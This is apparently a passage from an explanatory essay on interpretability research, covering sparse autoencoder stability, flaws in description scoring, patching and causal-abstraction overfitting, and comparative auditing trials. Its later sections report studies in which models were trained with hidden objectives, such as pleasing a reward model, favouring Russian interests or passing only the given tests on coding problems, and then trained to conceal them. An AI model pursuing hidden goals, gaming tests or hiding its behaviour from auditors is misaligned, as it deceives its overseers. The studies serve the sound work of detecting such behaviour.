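There is also evidence that SAEs trained on different text learn many of the same features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose that a model builds its representations from a fixed stock of "atomic" features, and that an SAE of limited size learns the ones most common in its training text. Two SAEs trained on different texts should then share the features that are common in both texts. In their experiments, between 26 and 59 percent of units had a match at the same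 0.7 threshold. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, had match rates of at most 15 percent and typically about 1 percent.

This makes partial overlap less worrying, because it gives a reason for two SAEs to differ even if both are right. But the overlap is a fairly weak test of the theory, which implies that "many" units should match but not how many, so 26 percent and 59 percent both count as successes. The comparison with principal components is more informative, because both methods used the same texts. These models turn a whole text into one list of numbers, so the result may not carry over to SAEs trained on individual tokens.

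Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether the units active on the original were still active on the paraphrase. In an SAE trained on GPT-2, units that were active at least half the time nearly always stayed active. Rare units, active between 0.5 and 5 percent of the time, stayed active in only 65 percent of cases.

Raising the limit on how many units can be active at once from 32 to 128 made this worse. The figure for rare units fell from 64.5 to 49.7 percent on average, although reconstruction improved. These SAEs keep only the highest-scoring units for each input. With a high limit, many units score close to the cutoff, so a slight change of wording can push one out and let another in. Some rare units may stand for a particular word or construction and should drop out when the wording changes, but a unit labeled "the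 user is angry" should stay active when the input is paraphrased.

### Different seeds

Training an SAE starts from random values, which a computer generates from a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 32,000 units each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the seed. The two shared 42 percent of their units by the strict test that Ghosh and colleagues later borrowed. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Across nine runs on the smaller model, about 35 percent of an SAE's units had no match in any of the other eight SAEs.

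Chance does not explain these matches. In a space of 768 dimensions, even the best of 32,000 random directions would usually have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with a given unit, far below 0.7. Runs with different seeds therefore find many of the same units. But nobody can tell from a single run which units will appear in another, and a good description of a unit does little to predict this. In one run, a unit responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The unit assigned as its match in the other run responded to characters inside longer words.

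Smaller SAEs are more consistent across seeds. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a match rate of 93 percent across five seeds for an SAE with only 15 units. The type of SAE also matters, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that a more stable type can account for less of the variance in the activations. In the most stable type, 81 percent of units reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs, and the SAE accounted for 83 percent of the variance. The TopK type, with about the same number of active units, accounted for 89 percent, but only 52 percent of its units were that stable.

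Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, enough to estimate how often each unit reappears. About 10 percent of units reappeared in at most 5 percent of runs. These unstable units mostly seem to be the less important ones. Their descriptions mentioned fragments of words 39 percent of the time, against 11 percent for stable units. Because unstable units are active less often, the team disabled four times as many of them as stable units, and this still damaged the reconstruction less.

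The unstable units also have something in common across runs. Suppose one SAE has three units at right angles to each other, and another SAE has a unit pointing equally between them. Its cosine similarity with each of the three is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so it doesn't match any of them, but it lies within the space they span. The two SAEs may represent the same space using different directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds consistently found the other 80 but divided the plane differently each time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable units approximated those of another run well. However, the space they span has an effective dimension around 60 percent of the whole. Two spaces of that size will overlap considerably whatever their orientation, so finding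 the same subspace in two runs is much less specific than finding the same unit.

A unit may fail to reappear because several sets of units describe the activations equally well, or because training got stuck before reaching the best set. Paulo and Belrose favour something like the second explanation, since an SAE's loss has many local minima where training can stop. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same units if, among other conditions, all the best solutions share the same units and training reliably finds one. If either condition fails, the units can differ, and a low match rate doesn't show which one failed. Longer training alone doesn't seem to remove the instability, since the share of unstable units in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

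Agreement between SAEs can also be misleading if they started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection. Other researchers had used that collection to match units between neighbouring layers, and some of the agreement they found probably came from the shared seed. The same may be true of Ghosh and colleagues' comparisons. Two of the three matched pairs they print as examples have the same position in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random values.

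An ordinary linear probe can be stable across seeds and still track the wrong feature. With a standard penalty on large weights, it has exactly one best solution, so every seed leads to the same direction, even if that direction tracks capital letters instead of the intended concept. Stability is more informative for SAEs, because their runs can disagree. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few units were stable, although the units' descriptions could still score well.

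### Which units?

A researcher who fixes the data and seed still has to choose how many units an SAE should have. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) investigated whether any number gives the right set of units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete, and none of its units can be broken down further.

One study compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes on GPT-2, from 768 units to 98,304, by adding units from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If an added unit improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and was now counting it twice. The study found many units of both kinds, and the first kind shows that the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

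The larger lists had a different fault: some of their units were compounds. If data consist of three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might have six units, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine, one for each combination, and use only the "blue square" unit. The sparsity penalty favours the larger SAE's solution because it uses fewer units at a time, even though "blue square" is plainly a compound. To look for compounds in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. It broke a unit for Einstein down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that making SAEs larger is unlikely to find canonical units, though they don't rule out that such units exist, and they advise choosing a size to suit the task.

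*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* disputes part of this. About 70 percent of the units in an SAE with 4,096 units had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 units. On this theory, small SAEs are incomplete because they leave out rare features, and compounds are a temporary stage that disappears as SAEs get larger. In one example, a unit for words beginning with "a" became harder to find as the SAE grew and more specific units for "ab" and "ap" took over. The original unit returned at the largest sizes. This effect disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more units at once, so the limit on active units may matter more than the SAE's size. Because Leask and colleagues worked with individual tokens and the newer experiments used whole texts, the two sets of results don't settle whether a large enough SAE would reach the same list each time.

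A researcher could also study the network's own neurons instead of using an SAE. The usual argument against this is that neurons are thought to mix unrelated concepts. Leask and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose, Ghosh and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues (in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*) all give this as background. All four papers cite *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, which studied the problem in small artificial networks.

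Work published in autumn 2026 challenged this view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons can be understood individually, and estimated that about nine in ten neurons in one open language model have one main function. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Arora and colleagues had already traced circuits directly through neurons, and Huang and colleagues cite that work as a reason not to treat SAE units as the only option.

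Part of the disagreement is about counting. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative values separately, so a neuron whose value rises for French and falls for computer code represents one concept on each side. Counted as a single unit, the same neuron mixes two concepts. Anthropic's result, taken literally, is also compatible with a neuron contributing different concepts on different occasions.

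Researchers had found real examples of neurons that respond to unrelated things, so the older view had some support. But as a general claim about large language models, it looks more like a working assumption than a finding. It motivated researchers to build SAEs, and an SAE that reconstructs activations well doesn't test it, because the SAE would produce units that look interpretable whether or not the neurons already were.

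Neurons have an advantage for replication because every investigator who opens the same network finds the same ones, with no seed, training text or dictionary size to vary. Their labels can still depend heavily on the texts used for labelling, as neuron 221 shows. Neurons also have to do better than random directions, which they didn't in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study.

### Scoring a description without reading it

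Replication is of little use if every repeat shares the same scoring flaw. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 scoring runs for 500 units of a GPT-2 SAE, stored on the public website Neuronpedia. As in Heap and colleagues' study, a language model judged whether marked tokens fitted each unit's description. Each text in which the unit was active was a 17-token excerpt cut around the point of strongest activity, so the peak was on the ninth token in 91 percent of these excerpts.

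A rule that predicts "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the description, scored 0.979, where guessing would score 0.5. The language models given the descriptions averaged 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks on the inactive texts were in random places, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be clear. But a rule that only counts the marks, regardless of their position, scored 0.969.

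The flaw takes another form in an OpenAI benchmark that tests how well a description predicts a neuron's activity. Its files start with the five texts on which the neuron is most active. Predicting activity on only those five gave a correlation of 0.227 with the true activity, while GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions reached 0.160.

None of this shows that the language models used the shortcuts. The position rule gave the wrong answer in only 16 cases per model, and the models showed no sign of following it in those cases. The shortcuts also may not have changed which units look best. Chen had another model score 49 units on the centred excerpts and again on excerpts cut at random places, and the two rankings correlated at 0.73. Scores were lower on the random excerpts for 44 of the 49 units, though those excerpts also differed in length.

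A second team could repeat the original scoring on 500 new units and get the same high numbers, because the software would cut the new excerpts in the same way. Swapping the descriptions between units is a better check. On the randomly cut excerpts, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activity when it was given the right description, and 0.013 when it was given another unit's. So those descriptions carry information about their units, which a score of 0.838 on the centred excerpts could not establish.

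## Intervention experiments: changing the network to test the claim

A description can predict a unit's activity on any kind of text and still describe something the network never uses. Researchers test whether the network uses it by changing the activations and checking what happens to the output.

The simplest change is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Patching replaces that contribution with a value from another run. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) apply patching to the prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Researchers store one component's activation from that prompt, then run "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

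A researcher can also patch along a single direction. If a and b are the activations on two prompts, and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

b + (v·a − v·b) v

Here v·a is the score of a along the direction v. The result is b with its score along v replaced by a's. Researchers call a patch like this an interchange intervention when they use it to test a proposed algorithm. They work out what the output should be after the swap if the network uses that algorithm, then check whether the actual output matches.

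Suppose the chatbot apologises in reply to 80 percent of angry messages and 20 percent of calm ones. The researcher takes a calm message that scores 2 along the anger direction and an angry one that scores 9, and adds 7 times v to the calm message's activation. If the network uses this direction to decide whether to apologise, the chatbot should apologise in reply to much more than 20 percent of calm messages patched this way.

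The researcher fitted the probe to activations and labels without using the chatbot's replies, so the replies after patching are use-novel. The prediction could also fail, since a direction can separate the messages perfectly without affecting anything later in the network. The researcher should also make equally large changes along random directions, because a large enough change in any direction may disturb the replies.

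Patching can also produce activations that would never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with activations that fill a disc. If the disc has radius 1 and is centred at (0, 0), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural activations. Replacing the first number of (0, 1) with the first number of (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41 from the centre. They found that three common methods moved real activations away from their natural distribution. They also mention experiments that multiply features by as much as 15.

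An unnatural activation is harmless if its difference from natural ones doesn't affect later layers. But it may set off a pathway that is inactive on ordinary text, and that pathway may happen to produce the expected answer. Swapping in a score from a real angry message is therefore a better test than setting the score to 100, though it doesn't remove the risk.

### Fitting the intervention

The researcher in this example chose the direction before looking at any replies. Many studies instead search for a direction that makes the intervention work, usually to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm.

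Causal abstraction makes that kind of claim precise. The researcher writes the algorithm as a few variables, each calculated from earlier ones, and maps those variables to parts of the network's activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable always affects the output in the same way as changing the matching part of the activations.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and "Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. If the giver was named second, the algorithm answers with the first name. If we replace the variable's value with the value from a sentence where the giver was named first, the algorithm answers "Kristi" instead.

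To make the matching change in the network, the researcher uses a map φ to turn the activation into a new list of numbers. The researcher replaces the numbers assigned to the variable with those from the other sentence, then reverses φ to turn the list back into an activation. If the network also answers "Kristi", the swap counts as a match. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that match.

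Distributed alignment search keeps the network's weights fixed and trains the map φ until the network's answers after each swap agree with the algorithm's. Those answers help set φ's free parameters, so, like the two-slit fringes, they indicate which map to accept if the network runs the algorithm but are poor evidence that it does.

How poor depends on how flexible φ is. Early users allowed only rotations of the activation space, which are linear. Sutter and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if φ can be any reversible map, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations, and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible answer. Roughly, a complicated enough map can then identify which inputs went into a swap and send the result to an activation that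 gives whatever answer the algorithm requires.

Their experiments suggest that training can find such maps in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights and a non-linear, eight-layer map φ. With random weights, every model reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on the giving task. The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the eight-layer map was almost perfect at every checkpoint before and after. A linear map came close to perfect only for the fully trained model.

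Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of "extreme overfitting". A flexible enough map can make all the swaps match whatever the network computes, just as a flexible enough curve can pass through any set of points. The Akaike score includes a penalty for this freedom when fitting simple curves, but there is no agreed penalty for alignment maps.

Held-out data is a useful test only if it differs from the training data in the relevant way. Sutter and colleagues scored their maps on swaps they hadn't used in training, so the perfect scores aren't a result of memorising individual swaps. But the names in the held-out sentences also appeared in the training sentences, and accuracy was low when the researchers tested the maps on entirely different names. Similarly, a cancer detector that works on new slides from the hospital where it was trained may fail on slides from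 another hospital.

Restricting φ to linear maps avoids the theorem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. That assumption has held up fairly well. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a variable non-linearly and using it in its computation. But interchange accuracy can't test the assumption, because a more flexible map tends to score higher whether or not the extra flexibility matches anything in the network.

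### A direction made from two unrelated ones

Linear maps can mislead as well. Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so the third does all the copying.

If we now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect this output if the direction carried the input, but neither of its two units normally affects the output. The first unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the patch turns that difference into activity in the second unit.

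They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the giving task. Using distributed alignment search, they looked for a direction that carries the order of the two names in one of the network's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks that process each token separately. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, by 46.7 percent on average, but patching the block's whole activation increased it by 8 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output, the reduction fell from 46.7 to 13.5 percent. The same check on a direction in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, lowered the reduction only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent. A reduction above 100 percent means that the model came to prefer the wrong name.

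Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check also rejects good directions. In the tiny network, they take the third unit, which really does the copying, and remove the part of its direction that can't affect the output. Patching from 5 into 1 then gives 1.8 instead of 5. The output is lower because the remaining part is shorter than length 1, and stretching it back to length 1 restores the output to 5. But doing the same to the misleading direction also gives 5, because only one direction in this network affects the output. So we can't use the tiny network to judge whether the check works.

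Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. In GPT-2, the MLP patch flipped only 4.2 percent of answers on a task where the model is right 91.6 percent of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a job, so one that moves the log-odds halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. That seems fair here, since halving the typical log-odds reduces the model's preference from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a learned direction, like any fitted model, needs many training examples and separate test examples.

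The dispute is partly over the word "illusion". The network does respond to the patch, so Wu and colleagues have reason to call this response a fact about the network. But the whole-block patch is strong evidence against the claim that the MLP normally passes on the order of the names.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem that doesn't need a normally inactive direction. If we take a model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are" and add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, the model's behaviour stays the same. But patching along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb, with a value from a sentence about a woman, can change "is" to "are", as if the model chose its verbs by gender. Real models have no such neuron, but they often have directions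 that separate inputs by something irrelevant to the task. Using linear maps, the researchers found features of this kind in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

If the angry-user researcher had trained a direction to produce the expected apologies, that direction might combine one that separates angry from calm messages with another that triggers apologies, even if the chatbot never connects the two. A direction computed from the labels alone could also combine them, but only by accident, because nobody selected it for its effect on the replies.

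### How many explanations fit?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in the network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activations. The circuits had 535.8 such interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

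They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places where each might be implemented. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible because they describe different steps or put the steps in different places.

Larger networks had even more competing explanations. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

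XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A realistic task would rule out more wrong explanations, but the problem would probably remain. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network, since any explanation that works for that purpose is enough. But it matters a great deal if a paper claims to have found "the" algorithm. To choose between two explanations, researchers need an intervention for which the explanations predict different results.

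### How often does a name survive an intervention?

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often an intervention supports a name that researchers gave an SAE unit from its activity alone. It tests units in two Pythia models, at two layers each. The researchers trained the SAEs on 60 percent of 1,200 Wikipedia passages, named the units using another 20 percent, and tested the names on the remaining 20 percent, so that no passage was used both to choose a name and to test it.

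The researchers named each unit after the next token that was most over-represented when the unit was active. The unit passed if that token was more than four times as common when the unit was active as in the text overall. They first tried this test on 16 null features, all of which failed. There were four for each combination of model and layer: a random direction, a real unit's direction with its numbers shuffled, a noisy copy of a real unit, and a unit that was hardly ever active.

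They then took the 150 highest-scoring real units from each SAE, 600 in total, and ablated them one at a time. If a unit's name is right, removing the unit should worsen the model's predictions of the named token more than its predictions of other tokens. They counted a name as supported if the difference between the two effects was more than 1.96 standard errors. They ran the same test on control units with similar activity but different names.

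Of the 600 units, 405 could be evaluated. Most of the others had names that were too rare in the last part of the text, which was used for testing. For example, 118 were named "send", from "Townsend", which appeared 140 times in a single article in the naming text and never in the test text. Ablation supported 45% of the evaluable units, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls.

So the names are informative, since an equally active unit with another name almost never passed. But by this test, more than half the names were wrong. The 16 nulls did not reveal this error rate. As the paper acknowledges, they were easy to reject, since all of them scored 1.2 or less against a pass mark of 4.

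A unit's name could also fail the ablation test because the test is too weak. To check this, the researchers ablated directions calculated to have a strong effect on the named token. In the smaller Pythia model, the test detected 90 percent of these directions. It supported the names of 40 percent of the real units and none of the controls. In the larger model, the check often failed, so the results are harder to trust. The researchers also switched units on where they were normally silent. This supported the names of 65 percent of the units, and neither intervention supported the names of 30 percent.

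The team fixed its main measure before the first run with matched controls, then changed several parts of the analysis after seeing the result. Such changes are normally a serious concern, but here they did not create the gap between the named units and the controls, because the first run had already given 0.46 for the named units and 0.07 for the controls.

The paper summarises such experiments with three rates. The null acceptance rate is the share of empty candidates that pass the descriptive test, here 0 of 16. The positive acceptance rate is the share of genuine candidates that pass. It is needed because a test that rejected everything would have a perfect null acceptance rate. The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted non-null candidates that also pass an independent test of what the claim implies. This rate was 0.45 for the SAE units.

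Suppose the angry-user researcher accepts any direction that correctly sorts at least 80 of 100 further messages:

| Rate | What the researcher tries | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Null acceptance | 40 probes trained on shuffled labels | 2 pass, 0.05 |
| Positive acceptance | 20 directions for things the model clearly uses, such as the message's language | 18 pass, 0.90 |
| Consequence agreement | 30 mood directions that passed, each patched to see whether the replies change as its name implies | 12 do, 0.40 |

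If another mood direction passes the accuracy test and nothing else is known about it, it has about a 40 percent chance of passing the patching test. The low null acceptance rate is less informative, because shuffled labels are easy to reject. A harder null would be a refund direction mislabeled "anger", which could easily pass the accuracy test.

### Backup pathways

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated a layer of attention heads, which move information between tokens, a later layer appeared to compensate. Suppose one head adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and when it is removed, a later head adds 2.5 points more than usual. The first head's direct effect is 3 points, but its total effect, measured by removing it, is only 0.5.

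*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation on a million tokens of text in a Pythia model with a billion weights. The model compensated only partly for the loss of many heads in the later layers, so ablating them still caused a small, noticeable change. An ablation that changes very little is therefore only weak evidence that a component doesn't matter, though a change in the output is still evidence that it does.

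Neuroscientists have faced the same problem. Hu and colleagues discuss a region of the mouse brain that is active while the animal prepares a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the region on one side of the brain, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the movement was due. Each side evidently backs up the other, which neither experiment could have shown alone. The equivalent experiment in a language model is to ablate a head together with its suspected backup.

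Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. Zebra finches stop singing properly as soon as experimenters silence a certain brain region, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. Suddenly silencing the region seems to disrupt other regions that normally receive signals from it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats backup as a case of overdetermination, in which several pathways are each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. Limiting researchers to simpler explanations, which helps prevent overfitting, doesn't address this because two real pathways can be equally simple. The paper instead recommends more targeted interventions.

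### From mattering to doing

An intervention may have a clear effect without showing what a component does. Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the two names in the attention heads of one GPT-2 layer. Using all the heads together gave an interchange accuracy of about 48 percent, and leaving out head 6 or head 10 lowered it the most. But head 6 alone scored 0 percent, and heads 6 and 10 together scored less than 20 percent. This is good evidence that head 6 matters for the order of the names, but not that it carries that order.

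To find out what the anger direction does, the researcher can patch it and check other outputs besides the apologies. Suppose the chatbot also summarizes each conversation for support staff. If the direction carries an estimate of the customer's mood, patching it on a calm message should produce both an apology and a summary that describes the customer as angry. If it only triggers apologies, the chatbot should apologize but still describe the customer as calm in the summary. If it represents refunds, the chatbot may start explaining the refund policy to someone who asked about opening hours.

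The researcher should write down these predictions before running the patch. A summary that calls a calm customer furious would be good evidence for the mood reading, but an unchanged summary would be weaker evidence against it, because the chatbot may have a second estimate of the customer's mood somewhere else.

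## Comparative trials: investigators with and without the tool

In most tests so far, the researcher knew what the tool was supposed to find. Someone who expects an anger direction can easily count a summary that calls a customer "impatient" as a success. In a comparative trial, two investigators who don't know the answer work separately, one with the tool and one without it. Researchers credit the difference between the investigators' results to the tool and call it uplift.

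Suppose a colleague secretly trains the support chatbot to offer angry customers smaller refunds. Twenty people each get a day to find out what is wrong with it. Ten can only chat with it, while the other ten can also see how each message scores along the anger direction. If four in the first group and seven in the second find the behaviour, the uplift is 30 percentage points.

The investigators don't know the answer, so they can't fit their reading of the scores to it. The control group shows how many people would have found the behaviour by simpler methods. It also lets researchers estimate the probability of success if the tool contributes nothing, which they need for Mayo's severity requirement and often have to guess. Groups of ten are too small, though. If the scores made no difference and everyone had a 55 percent chance of succeeding, the group with the tool would still lead by three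 or more successes about one time in eight.

### Finding what someone planted

In the best-known trial with human investigators, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a language model the hidden objective of pleasing the reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and trained it not to admit this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four blinded teams discovered the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) adds that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were among the techniques available, and that teams found the objective by inspecting active features.

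Four teams are too few to reliably estimate how much the tool helps, and no team can repeat the audit once it knows the answer. Later researchers therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start from scratch as often as needed.

AuditBench is the largest trial of this kind described here. Sheshadri and colleagues made versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some versions always flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, using either transcripts of an assistant behaving that way or 40,000 made-up documents describing tests in which the model had done so. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using either a milder or a more effective method, which gives 56 versions in all (14 × 2 ×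 2).

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 settings it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses. It succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model in each setting, or 896 times per setting. Allowing ten guesses raises the success rates, since an agent that had never spoken to the model could sometimes be right by listing ten common worries about AI. It affects the comparison between settings less, because the agent gets ten guesses in all of them.

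With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without using anything inside the network. An auxiliary model wrote many different openings, the target model continued them as plain text outside the usual chat format, and the agent read the results. Two other black-box tools that also used an auxiliary model to write inputs reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone.

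The five white-box tools included SAEs, activation oracles and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations directly into words. The other two steered the model by adding a direction to its activations, one meant to make it more honest and the other to make it confess. Averaged over the five, their effect depended on how the team had trained the target model:

| Planting method | Training not to admit | Success with white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
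|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9 percent, up from 40.2 |
| Transcripts | Milder | Within 1 point |
| Documents | More effective | 3.5 points lower |
| Transcripts | More effective | 3.8 points lower |

The average in the top row combines tools with very different results. Steering towards honesty lowered success by 11 points on those models, so the other four tools must have added about 11 points on average. Oracles and steering towards confession were the strongest overall, while SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. But the best black-box tool succeeded 86.6 percent of the time on the top-row models. If chat had been the only control, the oracles would have got credit for facts that a black-box tool could find more easily.

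Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a case where SAEs clearly helped. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs. It succeeded in 14 runs with oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. However, the team had used this model and 11 others while developing the tools, checking whether the tools' output pointed to the planted behaviour. The people adjusting the tools therefore knew the answer, although the agent didn't. Six of these 12 models belong to the only group in which white-box tools helped on average, so some of that group's average gain may come from the tuning.

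### When the evidence is there and the agent misses it

Several tools produced good evidence, but the agent failed to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One cause is neglect. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain text-completion tool, the agent never used it.

A tool can also distract the investigator. In one setting, the agent could read conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had already held with the target model. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri. They became better at finding models that defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but worse at finding models that withhold information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). Steering models towards honesty also caused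 distraction, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

The hardest step was turning evidence into a hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE features included ones for the input and output formats of programming competitions, a strong hint, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. They made similar mistakes with black-box evidence.

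A comparative trial measures the tool and the investigator together. If investigators with the tool do no better than those without it, the tool's output may still contain the answer, and a better investigator might find it. But finding a relevant feature in an SAE doesn't show that the SAE would help someone who didn't already know what to look for.

### How much a tool could add

A control investigator can also fail by not asking the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder, where a white-box tool appears to reveal something that the model would have explained if asked properly.

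The researchers trained 720 versions of a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten listed facts, such as whether to buy a car given its year, colour and horsepower. Each version followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. A third learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third learned no explanation. The investigator, again a language model, saw ten decisions and had to predict the other 90. When it had a white-box tool, it also saw the tool's output for the same ten cases.

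When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. In the other two groups, gradient methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. These methods measure how much the decision would shift if each listed fact changed slightly. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also prove an upper limit on uplift. Let Y be the decision to predict, X the new case, D the known decisions, V the model's own explanation and W the tool's output. If the investigator makes the best possible use of everything available, adding W can raise accuracy by at most

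√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

I is the mutual information, which measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If I is 0.02 (in natural-log units), the limit is √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the tool's output only repeats what the investigator could work out anyway, I is zero and so is the limit, even if the output is true. Real investigators overlook things, so a tool can help them by drawing attention to something in D. That may be useful, but it isn't evidence that the tool has extracted anything new from the network.

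### Traces of the planting

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that a model picks up naturally. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 models trained on narrow subjects using other researchers' methods. They ran each model and the original it came from on 10,000 passages of random web text, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. Although the text was unrelated to the planted behaviour, the difference for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes translated into words such as "culinary". Adding that difference to the model's activations made it write about baking when asked for something else.

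An agent with these readings identified at least the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the models. The best agent without them identified it for 39 percent, despite having ten times as many exchanges with the models. An agent that had the readings but asked no questions identified it for 82 percent.

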